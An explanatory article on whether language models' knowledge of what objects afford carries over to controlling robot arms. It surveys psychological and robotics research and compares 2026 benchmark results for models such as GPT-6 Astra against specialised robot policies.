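# Whether what language models know about the uses of objects carries over to handling them

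## What an affordance is, and how a language model can be connected to a robot

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular body in a particular situation. An adult can drink from a mug, carry water in it or use it to weigh down papers. An ant can do none of these things, but it can hide in the mug. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe affordances well. If asked how to stop papers blowing off a desk, one may well suggest putting a mug on them. It is less clear whether this skill helps the same model move a mug with a robot arm. Researchers have been connecting language models to robots for years, but the question became more pressing in 2026, when newer general-purpose models began to complete many simulated handling tasks while commanding the robot arm themselves.

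### Gibson's definition

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". He set out the idea in a 1977 article and reworked it as a chapter, *The Theory of Affordances*, in his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. There he defines the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. His first example is the ground, which supports a standing animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but the affordance depends on their size relative to the animal, so a pond that holds up a water bug will not hold up a horse. Similarly, a ledge is a seat if it is about knee-high, a height that differs between a child and an adult.

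Likewise, on Gibson's account, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand. A person can therefore grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a large object needs a handle to be graspable.

Gibson insisted that an affordance does not change with anyone's needs. A postbox affords posting a letter whether or not the passer-by has one to post. He also allowed that people get affordances wrong, like the man who takes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. So there is a fact about what an object affords, and an answer about it can be right or wrong. The design researcher William Gaver later named two ways for appearance and fact to differ, which Ardón, Pairet and colleagues (2020) recount in their survey, *Affordances in Robotic Tasks*. A false affordance seems to be there but has no real function, as with a placebo button,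 while a hidden affordance exists but is not evident.

Gibson also thought that people and animals see affordances directly, without first working out what kind of thing they are looking at. Someone can see that a stone would work as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer without having a name for it. A language model starts instead with the word "stone" and what people have written about stones. Psychologists still argue about Gibson's theory, but roboticists, as Ardón and colleagues describe them, care more about whether they can compute with a definition.

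### Object, action, effect

For computation, roboticists most often define an affordance as a triple of an object, an action and the effect of that action on the object. *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the relation as a function, effect = *f*(object, action). A robot that has learned this relation can predict what an action will do to an object. It can also plan, by looking for an action that would have the effect it wants on a given object.

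*Interactive Robot Learning of Gestures, Language and Affordances* (Saponaro, Jamone and colleagues, 2017) describes a humanoid robot that represented such relations as a table of probabilities. The table linked three actions (grasp, tap, touch), two shapes (sphere, box), three sizes and three speeds at which the object might move afterwards. For the same sideways tap, the robot predicted very different speeds for a small ball and a big box. The probabilities came from the robot's own earlier trials, so they describe what happened when this robot acted on objects rather than how balls behave in general.

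That is also why the triple can leave out the body, which stays constant as long as one robot collects all the data. Once a second robot is involved, the formula has to include the body, because one robot may have to pull what another pushes. *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences* (2024) allows for this in its notation. Some versions of the formula also add the agent's current state, because an agent with an object in each hand cannot grasp a third, even if the third is graspable.

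Another form of affordance replaces the effect with a probability of success. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a mobile kitchen robot a set of short skills, such as picking up a sponge. Each skill had an affordance function, which gives the probability that the skill succeeds if the robot starts it from its current state. They estimated this function by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and later rewards count in full, then the expected reward equals the probability of success, *p*, because 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*. This probability depends on how well the robot has learned the skill, so a low value for "pick up the sponge" may mean that the sponge is out of reach, or only that the robot is bad at picking up sponges.

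### General, situated and executable judgements

"Knowing what an object affords" can refer to three kinds of judgement, and much of the disagreement over language models comes from confusing them. A general judgement, such as "a knife can cut bread", is about a kind of object. A situated judgement, such as "this knife is within reach and its handle is free", is about a particular object in its current situation. An executable judgement is a choice of pose, path and force with which a given body would succeed.

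Probability makes the differences between situated, executable and general judgements exact. Let *s* be the state of the scene, *b* the body and *u* a complete movement, including its pose, path and force, and let *p*(success | *s*, *b*, *u*) be the probability that the movement works. The situated judgement "this robot can lift this mug" means that some *u* exists for which *p* is high. The executable judgement supplies such a *u*. A general judgement means that a suitable *u* usually exists for ordinary scenes and an ordinary body, which in everyday writing is an adult human's. Someone can be sure that a suitable movement exists without knowing how to produce it, as when watching a juggler.

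Take a mug standing on a table. Robotics laboratories have a standard one: the object set that Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, put together includes a mug of 118 grams, about 80 by 82 mm. A common research gripper, the Franka Hand, has two parallel jaws that open 80 mm, according to GlobalSpec's *Franka Emika GmbH Grippers Hand*, a product listing. The jaws have no room to spare around the standard mug, and a breakfast mug 90 mm across will not fit between them at all. (Nor would Gibson's five-inch cube, which is 127 mm wide.)

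The general judgement "you can pick up a mug by the body or the handle" is true of people, but this gripper can use only the handle, because the body of the 90 mm mug is too wide for it. If the mug is half full of coffee and stands with its handle against a wall, a person can still wrap a hand round it. The gripper can't reach the handle, but the rim is free, so the right situated judgement is that the robot can lift the mug from above, with one finger inside and one outside. A model that answers "by the handle" has named a sensible way to pick up mugs in general, but the wall rules it out here.

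The executable judgement needs numbers. The jaws have to straddle a wall of china a few millimetres thick, so the gripper must be in the right place to within a centimetre or so and turned so that its fingers close across the china rather than along it. Friction at the two fingers has to carry the weight, so 2*μN* ≥ *mg*, where *N* is the force of each finger and *μ* the coefficient of friction. With *μ* at 0.3, an empty mug of the standard mass needs about 2 newtons from each finger, and one holding 250 grams of coffee needs about 6. The Franka Hand can sustain 70 newtons, which is more than enough. But the jaws hold the mug at one edge and its weight hangs some 45 mm to the side, so a grip that is easily strong enough to stop the mug slipping may still let it tilt and spill. The sentence "lift it by the rim" is correct but leaves out all of these details.

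### Models, policies and simulators

A language model is a program trained mainly to predict text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far, and produces an answer by choosing one word after another. Most language models from 2025 and 2026 also take images as input, which makes them vision-language models (VLMs).

A policy is a program, usually a learned one, that turns observations into a robot's next movement. It may do only one thing, such as keeping a four-legged robot walking at a requested speed. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a more general policy. Engineers make one by training a vision-language model further on robot data so that, given camera images and an instruction, it outputs arm movements instead of words.

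A simulator is a program that computes how bodies and objects would move, much as a video game does. In *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations*, Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) used a game engine to place an object in an empty virtual room and push or throw it with a random force. They recorded its position 60 times a second until it came to rest or four seconds had passed. They collected thousands of these episodes using 39 virtual objects, with no physical objects to break. Researchers can also pause a simulator while a model computes its next command, which is impossible in the real world.

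### From naming a skill to setting torques

A control interface is the set of commands and sensor readings that connects a model to a robot. Interfaces differ in how much of the work the model has to do. The table lists them from most to least abstract, using the mug as the example task where it fits.

| Control interface | What the model outputs | What handles the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a skill | "Pick up the mug", chosen from a fixed list | A trained policy makes every movement |
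| Steering a policy | An instruction or a speed, or a decision to accept, alter or replace a movement that the policy proposes | The policy supplies most of the movements |
| Writing controller code | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program runs by itself, at full speed |
| Giving end-effector movements | "Gripper 3 cm down, quarter turn, close" | Standard geometry converts this into joint angles |
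| Setting joint torques | A turning force for each motor, many times a second | Nothing |

The end-effector is the gripper or hand at the end of the arm. In the last two rows the model has direct control, meaning that it chooses the movements itself, with no learned policy between it and the robot. Commands that set joint angles fall between those two rows.

The choice of interface greatly affects results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a technical report from October, tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and varied only the form of the commands. The model succeeded in 15.56% of attempts when it gave target positions for the end-effector, 18.06% when it gave directions and distances, and 9.72% when it set joint angles. The difference between the first two figures may be too small to mean much, but the drop for joint angles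 is harder to dismiss. Since the model and the tasks were the same, the drop cannot come from the model knowing less about the objects.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) compared interfaces across several robot bodies and found that the same model could look weak or strong depending on how it was connected. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks using end-effector commands. Every model did far better on such tasks when it supervised a VLA, but on the standard set every model also did worse than the VLA alone, so a good part of that success came from the VLA. At the bottom of the table, the models are too slow for most tasks. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator between commands.

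The judgements a model has to make depend roughly on its interface with the robot. A model needs good general and situated judgements to name a skill well, and the policy handles execution. If the model instead gives end-effector movements, it has to produce the executable judgement itself. We therefore can't tell from a success rate which judgement the robot's success depended on unless the interface is also reported.

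### What would count as transfer

Transfer here means that a model's correct judgements about affordances predict or cause its success in action. They can predict success without causing it.

To test whether a model's answers predict how well it handles objects, we can compare its success rate on objects it judged correctly with its rate on those it misjudged. Suppose a model judges how a robot should lift each of 100 mugs and gets 80 right. If it then lifts 40 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, its success rate is 50% in both groups, so its answers don't predict its handling, even though 80% of them were correct. If it had instead lifted 60 of the 80 (75%) and 2 of the 20 (10%), its answers would have helped predict which mugs it could lift.

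A larger or better-trained model may improve at both answering questions about objects and handling them without one helping the other, so improvement in both does not establish causation. To test for causation, researchers can supply or withhold the right judgement, keep everything else fixed, and see whether success changes. If a model writes "lift it by the rim" and then lowers the gripper's jaws around the body, its judgement was right but did not guide the movement.

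Researchers hold three broad views on how much transfer to expect. The first is that affordances must be learned by acting, and that text only describes what others have learned that way. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, makes a related point about language, that people learn what "red" means through experience with red things. The second is that knowledge from text and images carries over to action once a model is capable enough and has a suitable interface. Isola (2026) leans towards this view in *Robot-Use Agents*, writing that the old objections, that these models are too slow and too poor at spatial and physical reasoning, are starting to weaken. The third is that the language model should propose actions, while a trained controller determines which of them are possible and carries them out. Ahn and colleagues divided the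 work this way in their kitchen.

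## The view that affordances must be learned by acting

Psychologists argued for this view well before it could be tested on chatbots. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) set out to show that people know things about objects that word statistics do not contain. They wrote short stories in which a character uses an everyday object in an unusual way that readers had probably never seen or read about. They then compared students' judgments of the stories with a computer program's scores for the same stories.

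### Newspapers, matchbooks and word counts

In one story, Mike is freezing on a windy street and has to cover his face, but he can't afford a scarf. He goes into a shop, and what he buys depends on the version. In the "afforded" version he buys a newspaper, which is an odd choice but would work. In the other two he buys either a matchbook, which would not work, or a ski mask, which would work and is what people normally use. Twenty-four students read all three versions of 18 such stories and rated how much sense each made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

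The program used latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais proposed in 1997 as a theory of how people acquire knowledge, including word meanings. It counts how often each word occurs in each of many texts (37,651 here) and compresses the counts into a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word. Words that occur in similar texts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the words occur in unrelated texts. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

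The table gives averages over the 18 stories, with Mike's purchases as the example. The ratings come from the students who judged sense first.

| Version | Mike's purchase | Cosine, sentence and story so far | Cosine, key words (such as "face" and "newspaper") | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afforded | Newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Not afforded | Matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
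| Familiar | Ski mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The key-word cosines separated the familiar uses from the other two kinds. But the workable novel uses and the useless ones got the same score, though the students rated them three points apart.

Averaging explains some of this failure. Changing one word in a sentence of *n* words moves the average by only 1/*n* of the difference between the two words' vectors, so the cosines for whole sentences could hardly have differed. For this reason, Glenberg and Robertson also compared the key words alone. Averaging also discards word order, so "He covered his face with a newspaper" and "He covered a newspaper with his face" have exactly the same vector, and the program could not represent what was covering what. The result is strong evidence against this program but much weaker evidence against learning from text in general. According to the workshop report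 *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), Glenberg and Cameron Jones later gave similar sentences to three language models, and GPT-3 came closest to people but still fell short.

Glenberg and Robertson ran a second experiment, with 40 students, to rule out the possibility that matchbooks are just odder things to mention than newspapers. This time every object appeared in both a sensible and a senseless role. In one pair of sentences, Kate is cleaning up after a party and gets down on her hands and knees to scrape beer stains off either a floor tile or a ceiling tile. In the other, she reaches up with a broom to get gum off either a ceiling tile or a floor tile. Among students who judged sense first, ratings averaged 5.34 for the afforded versions and 2.25 for the others. The corresponding cosines averaged 0.31 and 0.30.

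A third experiment used nouns as verbs. "She booked the leg" is baffling out of context, but readers understood it at once in a story about a table with one short leg and a pile of hardcover books. When familiar words were used in new senses like this, 96% of paraphrases gave the intended meaning. The figure fell to 13% when the story used many of the same words but gave no reason to prop anything up. Among the afforded sentences, those with a higher cosine tended to be rated as making less sense (a correlation of −0.55).

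### The theory that readers simulate the action

Glenberg and Robertson explained these judgements with their indexical hypothesis. On this account, a reader of "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" first connects "the chair" to an actual chair, or to a mental image that preserves some of a chair's appearance. The reader then works out what that chair affords. Finally, guided by the grammar, the reader tries to combine the affordances of the chair and of Jareb into one action that a body could carry out. If Jareb is a baby or a pet fish, this last step fails and the sentence makes no sense.

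The students' ratings fit this account. In the first experiment, their ratings of how easily they could imagine each scene correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with their judgements of whether it made sense. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because someone who has decided by other means that a scene is absurd may well report that it is hard to imagine.

A stronger version of the theory holds that readers simulate an action with the same brain systems they would use to perform it. If so, reading about a movement should affect how people move. Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported such an effect when they asked people to judge whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies to press a button. People responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people,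 the effect was 155 milliseconds, and the average response took about 1.8 seconds.

The action-sentence compatibility effect failed to replicate in a large study. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested 1,278 people, after exclusions, in 18 laboratories. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. Glenberg himself was a co-author. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a later consensus paper, points out that the results within almost every laboratory had two peaks, one on each side of zero, and suggests that the complicated procedure may have produced opposite effects that cancelled out. That may be right, but the original theory predicted only one of the peaks.

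Other evidence for simulation remains. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto cited experiments in which magnetic stimulation that impaired motor regions of the brain also impaired people's understanding of related words. The newspaper and matchbook ratings do not depend on the button-pressing effect, although it is now less certain how readers arrive at those ratings.

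### Five world scopes

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, made a similar case to AI researchers. They sorted language-learning systems into five "world scopes" according to what the systems can learn from. The first is a curated collection of texts. The second is the written internet, where they placed most research of the time. The third adds sight and sound, the fourth adds action in a physical or simulated world, and the fifth adds interaction with people. Their slogan was that you can't learn language from the radio, from a television or by yourself.

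They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system that has read the internet may have picked up that oranges and baseballs both roll. One that has also seen them may notice that an orange gives a little when someone squeezes it, but it will probably misjudge the force, because people treat baseballs more roughly than oranges. They argue that only a system that has handled all three can appreciate that the orange and the baseball can be handled in similar ways because they have similar texture and weight, while the orange and the banana both have peel and are edible.

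They also asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expected even a system with endless hours of video to fail on this question, because the system had never thrown anything and could not test a guess.

These examples require different kinds of judgement. The plate question requires a general judgement, and anyone who has thrown both plates can write down the answer. "Will this car fit through that tunnel?", which they also use, requires a situated one. The argument is strongest for executable judgements, such as how hard to squeeze an orange. Someone who picks up oranges every day doesn't know how many newtons that takes, and Bisk and colleagues write that much of what people know about the world is "intuitive, possibly incommunicable by language".

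They also argue that text falls short because writers leave out what they assume every reader has seen, such as the fact that a full mug is heavier than an empty one. This reason is easy to confuse with the first, which is that people can't put some of their knowledge into words. Omitted facts can be written down, and the internet is large enough that someone may have done so, but more writing wouldn't supply knowledge that people are unable to express.

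Bisk and colleagues thought in 2020 that larger models and more text were reaching diminishing returns. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a tenfold increase in model size had recently raised accuracy by eight percentage points, leaving a quarter of the items unsolved. Language models have since improved far more than this suggested, although many now also learn from images, as Bisk and colleagues recommended.

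### How a system learns affordances by trying

To learn affordances by acting, a robot observes an object, picks an action, carries it out and records the effect, which it finds by comparing its sensor readings before and after. Once it has enough records, a learning program adjusts a function that predicts the effect from the object and the action, until the predictions match the recorded effects as closely as possible. The robot then predicts the effect of an action on a new object and tries the action. The outcome becomes another record, which is most useful when the prediction was wrong.

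Suppose the robot taps tins from the side, and its description of an object covers only shape. A tin rolls if it is lying down and slides if it is standing up. If the robot has tapped as many lying down as standing up, it will put the chance of rolling at 50% for every tin. That is a poor prediction for any of them, and more taps won't improve it unless the description also includes which way up the tin is.

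*Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) describes a robot that made this sort of correction for itself. While learning to push things, it added the object's position relative to its body to the information it used for prediction. After 4,000 rounds of exploration, it had found 12 affordances in most runs, including pushing one object with another, along with some that reflected correlations its designers had not expected. It correctly predicted that it could push each green object in the room but not itself.

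Most such work takes place in simulators, where trials are easy to run. In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments* (2020), an agent explores an unfamiliar simulated kitchen and earns a reward for each successful interaction. Its successes and failures also train a second model to mark what the agent can use, and how, in a camera image. However, the agent chooses among high-level actions, so Bisk and colleagues would probably not count this as embodiment. They exclude any learner whose possible actions and consequences someone could list.

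The main advantage of learning by acting is that nobody has to describe the robot's body, because its limits show up as failed attempts. *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025) reports a system that learned robot-specific affordances in simulation. The system kept a map of individual objects, so it could recognise the same object from another angle and attach the result of one trial to many views. The map could not yet represent objects that bend, come apart or have moving parts, such as cloth and cupboards. The system's designers expected it to need further training on a real robot.

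In an early attempt to apply this kind of learning to word meaning, Merullo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the paths of virtual objects in an empty room. They then examined whether the network's internal representations differed between objects that have a given affordance and objects that lack it. They tested six affordances, only some of which, such as rolling, appeared in the episodes. Networks trained on the three-dimensional data did better than ordinary computer-vision models trained on a similar task with flat images.

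But an untrained copy of the three-dimensional network scored nearly as well, so most of the advantage probably came from the data. A rolling object rotates as it travels, and a record of its position and rotation shows this without any training. The study also didn't include a body. A random force moved the objects and the network observed what happened, so the result is better evidence for the value of watching events in three dimensions than for the value of acting.

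### Whether acting is the only route

The claim that people learn affordances by acting is separate from the claim that nothing can learn them any other way, and the first is hard to doubt. The psychologist Linda Smith, whose talk Millhouse and colleagues summarise, recorded young children playing with unfamiliar objects beside their parents. The children learned an object's name more reliably if it was close and in the centre of their view when they heard the name, and holding it also helped. They were learning names rather than uses, but it would be strange if handling an object helped children learn its name and not its use.

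Glenberg and Robertson's experiments give only limited support to the first claim, because they did not examine how the students had learned about the objects. A reader has to know that newspapers are wide, flexible and fairly windproof to see that one will keep the wind off. People can learn this by holding a newspaper, watching someone else hold one or being told. The experiments show that readers can work out new uses from an object's properties, however they learned about those properties.

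The same paper contains the strictest argument for the second claim. A traveller who tries to read a foreign sign with a dictionary written entirely in the foreign language will never find out what the sign means, because every definition consists of more unknown words. Glenberg and Robertson argue that a program that has only words is in the same position, because nothing about the word "newspaper" resembles a newspaper. Adding facts makes matters worse, since with enough of them a program can connect almost anything to anything. For example, it can infer that a matchbook would cover a face, because a matchbook is cardboard, a factory can recycle cardboard into newsprint, and newsprint covers a face.

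They then consider a program whose stored codes are detailed enough to generate an image, which it could use to check whether two objects fit together. They reply that such codes would correspond to the shapes of things and so would no longer be arbitrary. This saves the argument but narrows it considerably. It now applies only to arbitrary codes, and not to a system that learns codes corresponding to shapes by reading. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on text can produce codes that preserve the shapes and sizes of objects.

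Curt Burgess, who had helped develop a similar word-counting program, argued in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000) that the test was unfair. He complained that Glenberg and Robertson hadn't given the program experience suited to the task, although their human participants had plenty. He also thought it was a mistake to test a store of word meanings on a task that depends on how a reader combines them. Both objections seem fair, but one could reply to each that a better program should then succeed.

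Some measurements from the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that text carries less information about bodies than about other things. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four language models. Some scales measured how pleasant or how concrete a thing is, and others measured how far people experience it through a particular sense or with a part of the body such as the hand. According to a summary by Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, the models matched people best on the scales that involve neither senses nor movement, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. Models also trained on images did better on scales related to vision.

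Bisk and colleagues would predict this pattern. Still, rating how much "cup" has to do with hands is very different from judging what a hand can do with a cup. Closing the gap also may not require a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on a sample of human ratings, without any physical experience, substantially improved the models' performance.

The main reply to the view as a whole is that text about objects is largely a record of what people with bodies have tried. If someone fans a fire with a newspaper, finds that it works and writes about it, a model trained on the passage learns from that person's trial. The cognitive scientist Max Louwerse has long defended a version of this idea. In *Knowing the Meaning of a Word by the Linguistic and Perceptual Company*, he argues that language encodes perceptual information and that people also rely on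 its statistics. Stevan Harnad, who posed the puzzle behind the traveller and the dictionary, still holds that language models completely lack grounding in the senses and in movement. But in *Language writ large* (2025), he suggests that language on a large enough scale may contain constraints that help to explain how well the models do without such grounding.

Roboticists already use a robot's own trials to refine knowledge it got from other sources. The system in *Visual Affordance Prediction for Guiding Robot Exploration* (2023) first learned from videos of people and other robots which changes to a scene were plausible, and the robot then practised making those changes by pushing, grasping and stacking. Other systems, described in the survey by Ardón and colleagues, start with a table of objects, actions and effects, and add a row when the robot finds in a trial that another action works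 as well or better.

People also make sound judgements about things that nobody could try. At the 2022 workshop, someone pointed out that we know what would happen to the moon if it fell into the sun. Glenberg answered that we reason by analogy with things we have handled, such as ice in a hot drink. That may be true, but it means that a judgement can go well beyond the experience it is based on, and it doesn't establish how much of that experience has to be first-hand.

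Even the executable judgement can partly be learned from writing. Nobody had to lift a mug to work out the grip force it needs. But the coefficient of friction in that calculation was assumed, and if the mug is wet, the only way to find the right value may be to grip it and see whether it slips.

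## The view that knowledge from text and images carries over to action

If writing about objects is largely a record of what people have tried, a model that has read most of it starts with the results of a huge number of trials. Some researchers think that, for many tasks, a model with this knowledge can handle objects without separate training in movement if it can also see, reason about space and notice its own mistakes.

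### Why a model might not need motor training

People have written down what mugs are for, how wide they are, what happens when a full one tips, and how to calculate the joint angles of a robot arm. Language models can draw general judgements about mugs directly from this writing. Most current models also take images, so they can make situated judgements too, such as that a particular mug's handle is against the wall.

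An interface that accepts end-effector movements removes much of the difficulty of choosing an action a robot can execute, because the model has to output only three coordinates, three angles and a gripper opening. A model that can place a part correctly in a 3D drawing already has much of the skill it needs to choose those seven numbers.

A model's first estimate of an object's position doesn't have to be accurate if the model can see the result and correct it. Suppose it misjudges the position of a block by 4 cm and halves the remaining error each time it looks at the result. After three corrections the gripper is 4/2³ = 0.5 cm off, which is close enough to pick up many blocks. The model can then pick up the block after four movements, where a policy trained on robot data might need only one smooth movement.

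This argument holds only if the object stays where it is, as a block does, while the model computes its next action. It therefore covers slow tasks that tolerate mistakes, but gives no reason to expect a language model to manage fast ones, such as catching a falling cup or juggling.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) connects this view to a wider pattern. Its title refers to a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on specialists' knowledge. If the same happens in robotics, general-purpose models may one day match policies that engineers train specially for robots.

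### GPT-6 Astra and the RoboDojo ranking

Few roboticists expected this to happen soon. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that language models had seemed useful for planning since 2022, but producing the movements proved harder. In 2023, Google's researchers tackled this problem by training a vision-language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, and other laboratories followed with vision-language-action models of their own.

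OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, concentrates on computer use, coding, science and security, and does not mention robots. It does report that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Williams, OpenAI's demonstrations of 3D modelling made people wonder whether Astra could control a robot. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its fifth attempt was surprisingly good.

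One video is little evidence of a success rate, but measurements soon followed. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Astra attempt each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks 50 times by giving end-effector poses. They compared it with the 40 robot policies that were on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Astra came first in both success rate and a score that gives credit for partial progress. The table compares its success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the specialised policies, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

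| Category of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% | 0.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 0.00% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% | 0.00% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 1.67% |
| Open tasks | 31.00% | 2.08% | 2.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 0.88% |

The average gives every category equal weight, so the ranking depends heavily on which categories the benchmark includes. DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five categories, and without the open tasks it would have led by 23.7% to 20.4%. It seems fairer to say that Astra was about as good overall as the best specialised policy, with different strengths. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) similarly summarises the RoboDojo result as a mixture of semantic strengths and limits in precise control.

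Astra's lead was also brief, as Williams notes. Still, GPT-5.5 had failed almost every attempt, and nobody had expected a chatbot's successor to compete with 40 robot policies. Other simulated tests gave similar impressions. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reported that Astra, without demonstrations, succeeded in 110 of 167 attempts at humanoid tasks.

### Looking, moving and looking again

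RoboCurve, a group that tests language models on physical robots, had Astra control two robot arms. In the first trials, the model had to pick up a red block and put it in a bowl. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 of 20. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%), but chance probably doesn't explain a gap that wide.

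Leet and colleagues at RoboCurve describe how such control works in a later and larger test. The model first receives the instruction, a description of how to operate the robot, and views from three cameras, one above the table and one on each wrist. It can then move, declare the task done, or give up and explain why. To move, it outputs a position, three angles and a gripper opening for each arm. Software converts these into joint angles, trims any command that exceeds what the arms can do, and limits how far an arm can travel in one move. After the movement, the model receives new images and readings and chooses again. It may make up to 40 choices per attempt.

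This is direct control, so any skill in choosing movements has to come from the model. But the software also handles the arm's geometry exactly, and the limits on movement guard against some of the model's mistakes.

Leet and colleagues used this set-up to test nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model attempted each task 20 times and earned partial credit for the stages it completed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. Astra scored 42.5% at its "high" reasoning setting. Astra also graded every attempt, including its own, from the camera footage. This could have biased the scores in its favour, though any bias was not enough to put it first.

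The bowl task is the most informative of the six. The bowls were wider than the grippers could open, so the grippers had to pinch them by the side wall. Every model identified this correct grip, but while five completed the task in at least 70% of attempts, the other four did so in at most 25%.

The difference lay in carrying out the grasp and checking it. A bowl's wall is so thin that the gripper's reading was almost the same whether it held the wall or nothing. The stronger models tried lifting the bowl to check whether they had it. The weaker ones often misread the number, let go of a bowl they were holding and tried to grasp it again. The weaker models also wasted many of their 40 choices through poor positioning. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32–39% for Astra and two of the other strong models.

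This result is only partly encouraging for the second view. The better models had somehow acquired the executable judgement that the weaker ones lacked, apparently without practising on these arms. But all nine models knew how to pick up a bowl, so that knowledge cannot explain why some did so much better than others.

Leet and colleagues fitted a trend to the record scores from July to October and found that the scores doubled every 53.9 days. Because a score can't exceed 100%, there is room for only about one more doubling, so growth in the scores must soon slow even if the models keep improving.

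### NVIDIA's pick-and-place test

In mid-October, NVIDIA researchers tested Astra on picking up objects and putting them somewhere else. Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) reports that Astra, without fine-tuning on robot data, succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it set the end-effector targets itself. That was far above the rate for π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence.

The benchmark, RoboLab-120, is a fairly broad test of this one skill. According to *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), it has 120 tasks for a simulated Franka arm at a table, and each instruction comes in a default, a vague and a specific wording. An attempt fails if the task isn't complete within its time limit, which ranges from 20 to 300 seconds. The limit counts simulated time, so researchers can stop the clock while a model makes a decision. NVIDIA's team presumably did so, since Astra averaged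 18.56 seconds per decision and would otherwise have had time for only one in the shortest tasks.

Many specialised models do badly on these tasks. On NVIDIA's leaderboard, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts in its best group of tasks, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 in 10%. Astra's 66.3% is therefore a strong result, and better evidence than the RoboDojo ranking that a general model can beat robot policies at ordinary handling. But the tasks suit the model, because picking and placing rarely needs millimetre accuracy and the objects stay still.

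### Puzzle pieces and long pauses

RoboCurve's first trials included a second task, in which the model had to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess. Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. In many of the others, it found the piece, gripped it by the knob and carried it to about the right place, but failed to line it up.

Looking again stops helping at this scale. In the block example, a few more corrections would reduce the error from 5 mm to below 1 mm only if the model could see an error that small and the arm could move by that amount. Once the piece touches the board, the model also has to deal with forces it can't see. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, describes a related weakness in Astra, which struggled to coordinate the fingers' contacts when it controlled a robot hand directly.

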